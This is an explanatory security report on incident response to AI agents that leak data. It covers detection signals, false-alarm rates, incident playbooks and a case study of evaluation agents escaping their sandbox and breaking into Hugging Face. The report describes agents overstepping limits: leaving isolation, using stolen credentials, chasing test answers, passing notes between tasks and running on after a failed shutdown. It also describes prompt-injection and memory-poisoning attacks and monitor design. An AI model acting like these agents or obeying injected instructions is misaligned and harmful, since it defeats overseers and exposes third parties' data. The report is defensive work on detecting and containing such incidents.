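| Source | Signs | What it can establish about AML.T0086 | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | New destination, connection while the user is away, unusually large upload | Where the data may have gone | Web research, software updates |
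| Process | An agent or MCP server is the parent of the program that connected | Which program sent it | Routine shell commands |
| Tool log | Arguments unrelated to the user's request | Which tool call carried the data | A workaround after a failed step |
| Content | Outside text read just before the connection | Whether an injection could have caused the call | Ordinary browsing or email |
| Configuration | New MCP server, changed tool description | Whether the tool may be malicious or poisoned | A developer trying out a tool |

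The tool log most closely matches MITRE's definition, because it records the parameters in which the data leaves. A network record alone is weaker evidence, since contact with an unfamiliar domain doesn't prove that any data left. Elastic tagged version 5 of its new-domain rule with AML.T0086, but tags version 7 more cautiously with AML.T0072, a technique for command and control. AML.T0086 also doesn't fit every case of exfiltration. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, without a tool call.

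A large upload is a useful sign, but a small one can still leak a password or key, since either fits easily into a single web address. A defender who searches only the minutes when the user was active could also miss an attack, because in one of the ReLeak attacks the request came up to eight minutes after the chat had ended.

 

Some detectors that scan outside text for instructions work well, and others work very badly. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared detectors on harmless tool outputs and found that the share flagged ranged from none to over 90%, depending on the detector. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30.1% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. A company should therefore test a detector on outputs from its own tools. A low false alarm rate is not enough by itself, because a detector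 that never flags anything also has no false alarms.

New MCP servers are common too. Elastic found more than 300 in use among its staff, 86% of them used by only one or two people. Agents also change their own settings and memory during normal work. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether operating-system records could separate such changes from malicious ones. Detectors with broad coverage flagged a substantial part of the legitimate activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks.

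### Why two signs are better than one

Agents routinely read untrusted content, and they often contact new hosts. If an agent reads untrusted content and then contacts a new host in the same session, the content could have caused the contact. Suppose that in 10,000 harmless sessions a day, agents read outside content in 4,000 and contact a new host in 500. If the two events were unrelated, about 200 sessions would include both. An alert on the combination would then raise about 200 false alarms a day, compared with 500 for an alert on new hosts alone. It would still catch an injected page that makes an agent send data to a new host, because that attack involves both events.

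*DriftNet* (2026) presents a detector that examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. In testing, it raised 14 false alarms, six of them on web tasks, where even legitimate browsing reached domains new to the user. The detector gave 12 of the 14 a probability of attack above 99%, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them.

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) measured a similar combination, in which an agent retrieves something from its stored memory and then sends a message. The attack requires this sequence, but across 13 models it also appeared in between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be real. Checking for outside recipients didn't solve the problem, since that check flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders. Leong had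 recommended the sequence as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew the advice after these results.

In a useful combination, therefore, the read must come before the connection, and the log should show whether the agent had also opened private data, which would complete Willison's lethal trifecta. The user's request matters most, because a connection to a new host is unremarkable if the user asked for web research but much more suspicious if the user asked for a summary of one page. The log must also include text that the software adds to the context automatically. With one model, Leong found the retrieval step in all 80 successful attacks where the agent fetched the memory with a tool, but in none of the 141 where the software inserted it.

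Alerts triggered by a new host alone are still worth keeping at a lower priority, because a rule that required both signs would miss a malicious tool that contacts its author by itself.

### How many false alarms to expect

Even a detector that makes no mistakes in testing can produce too many false alarms in use. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms in a test of 120 independent harmless sessions. If its true false alarm rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{120}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

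$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.025$$

Dividing 3 by the number of sessions is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer, 3/120 or 2.5%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true rate could be far lower. But at 2.5%, a company with an assumed 10,000 harmless sessions a day would get 250 false alarms, which would take about 42 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. If one more session a day were a real attack and the detector caught it, only one alert in 251 would be real.

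The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare real attacks are when judging an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. Analysts who see so few real attacks may stop checking alerts carefully.

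One remedy is to check alerts in two stages. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes deployed systems in which a fast filter screens every tool output and passes only suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. If the slower check upheld one false alarm in 20, the 250 false alarms a day would fall to about 12 or 13. The slower check would also dismiss some real attacks, so a company has to measure both kinds of error.

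A tester would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to show, with the same confidence, that a detector causes no more than one false alarm in 10,000 sessions. Few laboratory studies are that large, but the company in this example runs that many sessions in three days. It could first run the detector without blocking anything, as CNCF recommends for Prempti, and have analysts review the alerts to see how many are false.

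## The Coalition for Secure AI's framework: steps for containment and recovery

When an alert turns out to be real, the security team has to stop the agent from sending more data, find out what it has already sent, and return it to service safely. Most security teams have playbooks, or written steps, for ransomware and stolen accounts. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that very few have one for an AI assistant that has been obeying a stranger's instructions. One public attempt to fill the gap is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, dated 27 October 2025, from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open. The framework gives good advice on saving evidence, but its playbook for prompt injection leaves out most of what a team would need to do about an unauthorised connection.

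### How the framework adapts NIST's guidance

The coalition started from 2012 guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review after the incident. Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm before removing its cause. Eradication means removing the cause and everything it left behind.

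Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that guidance with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3). They explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They also dropped the detailed instructions because techniques change too often and vary too much between organisations for a single fixed document. NIST now groups its advice under six functions that cover all of an organisation's security work. Govern, identify and protect are mostly preparation, while detect, respond and recover make up the response.

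The coalition adds AI details to each function. Under "identify", for example, an organisation keeps an inventory of its models, datasets and prompts. Under "respond", it switches to a safe earlier version, limits use of the service or revokes leaked keys. The coalition's workflow still follows the four phases from 2012, but this matters little because NIST lets organisations use whichever incident response model suits them.

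The most useful part of the workflow matches containment to the type of system. For an agent with tools, the coalition recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. For a system that searches documents, it recommends quarantining the suspect source. For a model with memory, it recommends resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. These last two steps would also destroy much of the evidence. The coalition calls for "forensic copies before containment", but a hurried reader could miss this because it comes after the list of things to reset and purge.

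### Why rerunning the agent is no substitute for logs

Investigators can often repeat an ordinary attack to see how it worked, but this is unreliable with an agent. A language model usually generates each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to a different tool call. The web page the agent read, its saved memory or the model version may also have changed since the incident.

Suppose an injection works in 20% of attempts and investigators rerun the session ten times. The probability that all ten runs look harmless is

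$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. Ten harmless reruns would therefore be weak evidence that the agent sent nothing the first time. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend working from the logs instead, reading the recorded events in order without asking the model to produce them again.

This is possible only if the software recorded enough. The Coalition for Secure AI wants investigators to be able to retrieve the system prompt, the user's prompts, the model's settings and exact replies, and a record of calls to outside components such as MCP servers. It also wants them to have the documents the agent retrieved, the identity behind each action, and a session number that connects records from different systems.

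Many companies deliberately record less than this. Elastic's hook script, for instance, leaves out prompts to protect employees' privacy. Microsoft warns in *Incident response for AI* that minimal logging and short retention limit what investigators can later establish, and advises companies to settle the conflict between privacy and logging before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest keeping the logs but treating them as sensitive data, with strict access controls and a fixed retention period.

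If investigators use an AI assistant to read the logs, the hostile text may work on that assistant as well, so the coalition recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. A commercial model may also refuse to analyse the text because its safeguards treat it as a harmful request. Meghnagi and colleagues advise approving an alternative in advance, such as an open-weight model that the company runs itself.

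### A playbook for injection that never blocks a host

The framework includes six sample playbooks. The one for prompt injection begins with a program that scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack templates. If the program finds a match, the next step depends on where the injection was. Otherwise, the playbook ends.

| Place of the injection | Response |
|---|---|
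| User's input | Suspend the session and have a person review the prompts |
| Retrieved web content | Re-rank, filter or remove the content |
| Agent's settings | Take the agent offline |

In all three cases the team then alerts the company's security centre and records the incident.

Indirect prompt injection through a web page falls in the middle row, where the response is weakest. The agent keeps running, and the injected text may still be in its context. No step blocks a host, revokes a credential or checks whether data has left. The playbook starts with a scan for known templates, which will miss many rewordings, and it has no starting point for a team that first notices a strange connection. It also uses a type of step that isn't in CACAO, the format the coalition describes for machine-run playbooks, so it is better treated as an outline than as something software could run.

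A different playbook in the same collection fits better. It covers attacks that trick a server into handing over a cloud machine's credentials, as in the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed data on more than 106 million people. The response team isolates the machine, disables its keys, cuts excessive permissions, checks storage logs to see what data was taken, and notifies regulators and customers. Nearly all of these steps apply when an agent has sent data to an unauthorised recipient.

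### Microsoft's two playbooks

In March 2026 Microsoft published a five-step playbook for what it calls prompt abuse. The steps are to find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and keep watching for new problems. Microsoft matches each step to its own products, so the playbook is easy to follow for companies that have those products and much less useful for others.

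In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise a news article, and hidden text in the link makes the summary misleading. The tool can't run code, send email or transmit data, so no data is lost whatever the security team does, and the example can't show how well the playbook would handle a leak. Only the fourth step of Microsoft's playbook is mainly about response. It includes blocking access through the company's identity system, which the coalition's injection playbook lacks. But Microsoft's playbook has no step for blocking a destination, replacing exposed keys or testing an agent before a restart.

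Microsoft (2026) added a second playbook in June, for investigating its Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which service was involved. They then work out which files and messages the system accessed before they interpret the alerts. This order guards against reading too much into one alert. According to TechInformed, Microsoft treats its own jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack, not as confirmation.

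TechInformed also reports that the audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and replies. Investigators have to get that text from separate Microsoft tools. A company that has never tried to do so may find out during an incident that it lacks the licence or permissions it needs.

These playbooks are based on expert judgement and long experience with other kinds of incident. None comes with a trial showing that teams who follow it do better. Public accounts of real responses, such as Hugging Face's in July 2026, are still rare.

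### Steps after an unauthorised connection

The order of steps below draws on advice from the coalition, NIST and Microsoft, and on the cases in earlier sections. A team with enough people can do several steps at once.

1. Confirm the connection and set its severity. The analyst compares the user's request, the tool call and the network record, and asks the user if anything is unclear. Even a blocked attempt can count as an incident under NIST's definition, which includes imminent threats, because the hostile text is still there and the next attempt may succeed.
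2. Block the destination for every machine, because other agents may have read the same instructions. The block is easy to undo if the alert proves false.
3. Pause the agent or disable the tool, since the agent may try another destination.
4. Save the prompts, tool calls, retrieved content, network logs, settings and memory. The page must be saved as the agent received it, because a site can change its text or show different visitors different versions.
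5. Suspend the agent's identity and revoke every credential it could reach, including those it doesn't seem to have used. Someone who has a copy of a key can use it from anywhere, so pausing the agent doesn't make the key safe.
6. Search for other agents that read the same content. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that skips this kind of search may let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.
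7. Remove the source from mailboxes, shared folders and search indexes, or block it if it belongs to someone else.
8. Restore the agent from settings that the team knows to be good, with new credentials. New keys should come only at this point, because a compromised agent could leak them as well.
9. Replay the case in isolation before restarting the agent.

Meghnagi and colleagues cite a severity-rating method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The response team scores an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five measures: its effect on the AI system's performance, on data, on availability, and on reputation and finances, and the effort needed for repair. The highest score becomes the overall severity. If an agent leaks one important key but still works perfectly, data might score 4 and everything else 1. The method rates this incident 4, whereas an average would give 1.6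 and understate it. They also advise counting what the agent could have reached as well as what it did, which matters early on, when nobody yet knows what the agent did.

### Stopping at once or saving the session first

The coalition wants evidence copied before containment, while Microsoft's *Incident response for AI* puts "containment before investigation". The two conflict less than they seem to, because only some ways of stopping an agent destroy evidence.

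Blocking the destination at the proxy doesn't affect the agent's session, so there is no reason to delay it. Ending the agent's process can erase the current context, temporary files and anything else the software hadn't yet written to a log. Deleting its container, the closed-off environment in which many companies run agents, can erase even more. Freezing the session takes seconds and preserves almost everything, so if the software allows it, the team should block the destination, freeze the session, copy it and only then shut it down.

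If the team can't freeze the agent and data is still leaving, it should stop the agent even though this loses evidence, because data that has reached an attacker can't be retrieved. Logs on the proxy and other machines will survive. Waiting is more reasonable when the block is working and the remaining risk is small. Nelson and colleagues describe a riskier option, which is to move the attacker into a sandbox and watch. They advise consulting lawyers first and warn that the delay can be dangerous. There is little reason to try this with an agent controlled by prompt injection, because the saved text already contains the attacker's instructions.

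Blocking the destination doesn't always work. The Claude Cowork attack used Anthropic's own service, and SearchLeak used Bing. Blocking such hosts would stop the agent or a lot of ordinary work, so pausing the agent becomes the first step. If the assistant runs on its supplier's servers, the customer usually can't freeze the session, but it can disconnect the assistant from mail and files, block the user's access, and ask the supplier to preserve the logs before they expire.

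### Disabling one tool or the whole agent

The right choice depends on where the fault is. If a tool's own code made the connection, as with postmark-mcp, the fault is not in the model, and removing the tool from every machine stops the leak. The team must still treat each of those machines as possibly compromised, because the tool's code ran there with the user's permissions.

If injected text misled the model, disabling one tool may not be enough. The text is still in the context, and the agent may use email to do what it can no longer do by fetching a page, so the team should stop the whole session. If the team can't tell whether injected text or a malicious tool was responsible, stopping the agent is safer because it covers both cases, provided that the tool's process stops too.

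When hundreds of customers rely on the same agent, a full shutdown interrupts service for all of them. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore recommend preparing several levels of containment for each system and practising them. A company that can cut off one data source within minutes, without reinstalling the whole application, can often keep the rest running, but only if its engineers built separate switches beforehand. For example, an assistant that loses access to customer records could still answer questions about opening hours.

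### Why a restart may not remove the instructions

Restarting an agent empties its context, but many agents save notes that their software loads into later conversations. If an injected instruction has got into the notes, the agent will read it again after every restart.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how this could happen in the consumer version of Copilot. CoSnitch is a group of three flaws. One let a link start a prompt as soon as the victim clicked it, and another let Copilot send data out while fetching a web page. The third let hidden text on a hostile page get Copilot to save the attacker's instructions permanently in its memory when a user asked for a summary of the page, while the user still received a normal-looking summary.

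The saved instructions had no expiry date. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device did not remove them, because those steps only affect who can log in. The user had to find the entry in Copilot's memory settings and delete it. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in August 2026. TechRadar reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for the flaws as a group. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack. Neither account mentions Microsoft removing instructions saved before the fix, so a user who suspects an attack should still check those settings.

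The business version has had similar problems. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, based on a talk by Rehberger, covers flaws in both versions that have since been fixed. One attack it describes combined lasting instructions with data theft.

Inspecting memory can be hard for a security team. Varonis reports that the only record of the memory change was in Copilot's settings, with no process, file or log entry that security software would flag. TechInformed reports that investigators can retrieve Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory content through Microsoft's compliance tools. If an employee uses a personal AI assistant for work, the employer will probably have to ask them to open its settings.

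The coalition's two playbooks for poisoned memory are more complete than its playbook for prompt injection. The response team cuts off access to the suspect entries, takes a snapshot, and has a person compare the entries with earlier, harmless ones. It then deletes or relabels the bad entries, and resets the agent if those entries have affected its planning. The comparison is easiest when each entry has a date and a source. Without these, the safest course is to delete everything saved since the agent first read the hostile content, although the user then loses useful notes.

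Users may also share an agent's memory. The coalition summarises research on an attack called MINJA, in which someone with ordinary access got agents to store false reasoning that later affected answers to other people. Clearing one user's notes there would not protect the others. Similarly, deleting a document may leave its text in the search index from which the agent retrieves it, so the coalition's playbook for poisoned document labels includes rebuilding the index.

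Backups need the same caution. A backup made after the agent first read the hostile page may contain the bad memory, so the team needs one from before then. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking every backup for signs of compromise before using it. For an agent, this check should include the instruction files it reads automatically, its list of MCP servers and any scheduled tasks.

### Testing before the restart

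The test uses a copy of the agent with invented data, dummy keys and no route to the real network. The team gives this copy the saved page and records any connection it tries to make, much as Lan and colleagues did with their collector.

One clean run is weak evidence that a repair worked. If an injection originally worked 20% of the time and the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing only clean runs would not fall below 5% until the 14th consecutive run. For an injection that worked 5% of the time, it would take 59 runs. Testing the block takes far fewer, because a proxy that compares a host name with a list gives the same result each time. The team should therefore rely mainly on the block and treat the model's improved behaviour as extra protection.

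Meghnagi and colleagues also recommend rerunning ordinary tasks, since a stricter prompt or a new model version can break unrelated work. Microsoft advises a period of continued testing and monitoring under varied conditions after the restart. The monitoring could focus on the blocked host, attempts to use the old keys, and new entries in memory.

### Who needs to be told

People whose data left the company need to know what was taken and what they can do, such as changing a password. The vendor of the agent or tool also needs a report, because it may hold the only complete logs and may be able to protect other customers. The coalition advises removing personal data from such reports.

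The law often sets deadlines for reporting a breach. The coalition notes that all 50 US states have breach notification laws, that health and financial data have their own rules, and that EU rules set strict time limits. Lawyers should hear about an incident early, because a deadline may pass before the investigation ends.

California and New York also require reports of serious AI safety incidents, but only from frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. California's law covers all of these developers, while New York's covers only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A shop or hospital that only uses an agent doesn't have to report under either law, though breach laws may apply to it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's deadline is 15 days, and New York's will be 72 hours when its law takes effect on 1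 January 2027.

### An invented incident, from alert to restart

The following incident is invented. A kitchen-equipment wholesaler has an AI buying agent that runs on the company's own server. It can fetch web pages, read the shared drive and send email, and it saves notes between sessions. All its web traffic goes through a proxy that logs the full URL of each request. On Tuesday morning an employee asks it to summarise a page on a supplier's website.

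| Time | Event or decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 09:41 | The proxy raises an alert when the agent contacts a domain that is new to the company | The agent had opened a private file earlier in the session |
| 09:49 | The analyst declares an incident with severity 3 out of 4 | The address contains a line from a customer price file, and the employee asked only for a summary |
| 09:51 | The analyst blocks the domain for all machines | The block doesn't disturb the session |
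| 09:53 | The analyst freezes the whole agent | The hostile text is still in its context, and it can also send email |
| 09:55 | The analyst copies the session, logs, page, settings and memory while a colleague revokes the agent's keys | The keys include one for an ordering system that the agent never used but could have reached |
| 10:30 | The company's lawyer gets a first account | Notification deadlines may already be running |
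| 10:45 | The team finds that a marketing agent read the same page on Monday afternoon, and freezes and copies it | It contacted no strange host but saved a note containing the instructions |
| 11:30 | The team blocks the page, removes its text from the search index and phones the supplier | An intruder had altered the supplier's website |
| 13:00 | The team rebuilds both agents from Sunday night's backup | Monday night's backup contains the bad note |
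| 14:00 | The team replays the page 60 times in isolation and runs a set of ordinary tasks | The model attempts the connection 3 times, and a new proxy rule refuses all 3 |
| 16:00 | Both agents restart with new, narrower keys and without email | The team wants two weeks of monitoring before it restores email |
| Wed 10:00 | The company informs the affected customers and the supplier of the agent software | The team now knows whose prices were in the file |

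The proxy log later showed that the agent had sent two more requests between the alert and the block, while the analyst was reading the tool log. An automatic hold could have stopped both, as well as the first request. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment while letting responders choose further actions. The wholesaler now does this with a rule that blocks requests to any host not already on its supplier list once a session has opened a private file. The rule will sometimes interrupt legitimate research, but the employee can start a separate session for that.

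The decision to restart the agent also depended on this rule. The model still followed the page's instructions in 3 of 60 runs, so restarting the agent with its old network access would have been unsafe.

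## Hugging Face in July 2026: a response to an intrusion by agents

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents came from an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. Nobody has reported an injected instruction or a malicious tool as the cause. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the test's solutions and had inferred that Hugging Face might have them. The models left their isolated environment through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter outside systems. Both companies have since published detailed accounts of their response, which is rare.

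OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes one influence that resembles an injection. Agents left notes in the package service, and some agents strayed from their tasks after reading them. But the notes came from other agents working on their own tests, not from an outsider. The difficulty of the test also contributed. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes were among them.

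### Two investigations of one event

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents are active in its production systems | The evaluations continue |
| 13 | Contains the intrusion | – |
| 16 | Discloses it publicly | – |
| 17 | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
| 19 | – | Receives an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the evaluation |
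| 20 | Confirms that credentials match | Recognises that both companies are investigating the same event |
| 21 | – | Discloses its models' involvement |

OpenAI discovered the link almost by accident. Its responders had saved files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. Whichever date is right, the companies might have found the link several days sooner by comparing server names and accounts, though neither has said when Hugging Face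 first noticed the server name.

### Monitoring at the source and at the target

Hugging Face could stop the agents only in its own systems. After it did so on 13 July, agents in the evaluation kept working at OpenAI for another six days and attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Much of the traffic had reached Hugging Face through other companies' services, so its origin was hard to identify from the outside. In its disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face said it still did not know which model had powered the attack.

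The organisation running an agent can trace an outgoing request to a particular session and task, and stop that session before it reaches anyone else. It may also be the only one able to find all the victims. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. A target can detect harm that the source has missed or misunderstood, as Hugging Face did here, but a company that runs agents shouldn't count on outsiders to report their behaviour.

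The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of identities inside OpenAI's network, not the connections to Hugging Face, which had begun more than a week earlier. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone, detection could have taken even longer.

OpenAI had already received several warnings, so more telemetry alone would not have been enough. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the package service to exchange notes and move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

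OpenAI acted on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the known flaw blocked. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents still had a reason to look for another route to the internet, and just after midnight on 8 July (UTC) an agent reached it again.

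### How Hugging Face contained the intrusion and recovered

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model helped detect the intrusion. The company's monitoring looks for unusual events in its telemetry, and the model separates likely attacks from everyday noise. Several related signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face has not published the system's false alarm rate, so other companies can't judge how many harmless alerts they would have to review for a similar result.

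Speed mattered because the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that an alert had reached responders too late, although the company does not say so.

Hugging Face's other steps largely followed the usual order of containment, eradication and recovery. It closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, removed what they had left behind, and rebuilt the affected machines. Rebuilding is safer than cleaning because an intruder with full control of a machine can hide changes almost anywhere on it. Hugging Face also tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters and checked that its published packages and software images were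 clean.

The company revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. At least two of the stolen credentials no longer worked by the time of OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, which gave limited independent confirmation of this work. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

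Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement, apparently before anyone knew that the intrusion came from another company's test. Reporting early was sensible because investigators may be able to obtain records that a victim cannot, and some of those records may expire before the victim works out who was responsible.

Hugging Face's first public account, on 16 July, was necessarily incomplete. The company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and was still assessing whether customer data was affected. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. If a company waits for a full count before disclosing anything, its users remain exposed in the meantime.

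### Analysing 17,000 actions in hours

The agents left far more evidence than a person could read quickly. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's later count of about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions took place on Saturday 11 July. An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, and reviewing the groups at the same rate would take about 105 hours.

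Hugging Face used agents built on a language model to analyse the attacker's full action log. The agents put the events in order and extracted indicators of compromise, traces such as addresses or file names that responders can search for on other machines. They also listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face reports that this took hours rather than the usual days.

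The list of credentials was probably the most urgent result, because it identified the keys that responders had to revoke. A mistake in it could also do the most harm, since a key missing from the list might stay valid. Hugging Face has published no error rate for the analysis and no comparison with human analysts. Replacing further credentials as a precaution made the response less dependent on the model's accuracy.

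The speed also depended on a good log. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. Victims of other attacks may have no such record, and model-assisted analysis can't recover events that nobody logged. The first analysis also didn't identify the attacker, and doing so required evidence from OpenAI.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which run on their suppliers' servers. The work involved giving them large amounts of real attack material, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face says the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Someone investigating an attack could submit much the same text as someone trying to repeat it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as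 Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, where a supplier's filters don't apply. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test an open-weight model before an incident.

Confidentiality is a strong argument for this advice. The attacker's log referred to live credentials, and Hugging Face didn't have to send them to another company during a breach because it ran a model on its own machines. A supplier also can't make a local model unavailable by suspending the account or changing its filters. Meghnagi and colleagues had already recommended approving an alternative model in advance, and this case shows the problem can occur in a serious incident.

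The advice is less practical for a small company. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, so it had the staff and hardware to set one up under pressure. One reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a smaller model would be enough for companies without a large server, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. Hugging Face didn't compare its model's results with those of other models, so the case doesn't show how good a model has to be.

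A supplier can instead give vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the incident. Such programmes avoid the cost of hardware and keep the safeguards in place for everyone else. But the data still goes to the supplier, and a company that applies during an attack may not get access in time.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and the origin of the attack supports that view. The agents were OpenAI's own, running with safeguards reduced for the test, although Hugging Face had suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI reports that the filters on its public products would have flagged the test's dangerous output. Such filters can therefore hinder both attackers and responders. A company that can afford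 both should arrange trusted access and keep a local model ready for material that must not leave its network.

### What OpenAI says it changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied the affected kind of research workload all outbound access. It later removed the package service from that environment. By 23 July it reported that every workload using the experimental model's family had stopped, but on 29 July it found another version still running with little traffic. An organisation without a complete list of its running agents can easily declare containment too early.

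In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger isolation and much wider monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, the on-call teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

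This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than faster detection does. On that day the responders confirmed that the agents were misusing the package service, but still let them continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty alone would be enough to pause. OpenAI also states that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight.

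Detection had improved since July, but a later incident exposed a weakness in the automatic shutdown. On 20 September another research model reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of name lookups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, but the shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

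Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October the company ended internet access for frontier models in training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company's strongest models then attacked the new offline environment and found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Those findings are a good reason to keep testing, and to have a separate way of stopping a model when isolation fails.

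OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, confirms that frontier training has no live internet access and that a halt order stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the halt order, which connects every research workload that runs a model and is designed to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room goes down, model output stops.

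The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene. Under the August rule, up to an hour could pass before that decision. That would still be much faster than on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. But an hour can be too long to protect credentials. On 11 July, live Hugging Face credentials were in the agents' shared notes 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from a production server. Only a network block or a working automatic stop can protect credentials at that speed.

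### Which lessons apply to prompt injection

A company that runs its own agents can copy the central stop and the rule to pause when in doubt. Both work whether an injected instruction or the agent's own task caused the connection. A customer of a hosted assistant can't install a central stop on the supplier's servers.

OpenAI saved evidence before removing it, and the saved files led it to Hugging Face. This practice is just as useful after a prompt injection, as is searching for what earlier sessions left behind. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found key material from the earlier activity in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Instructions that CoSnitch could leave in Copilot's memory would survive a restart in much the same way.

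Large-scale analysis matters less when an injected page causes only one request, because a person can read that session in minutes. A hosted model may still refuse to help, even when the text is short.

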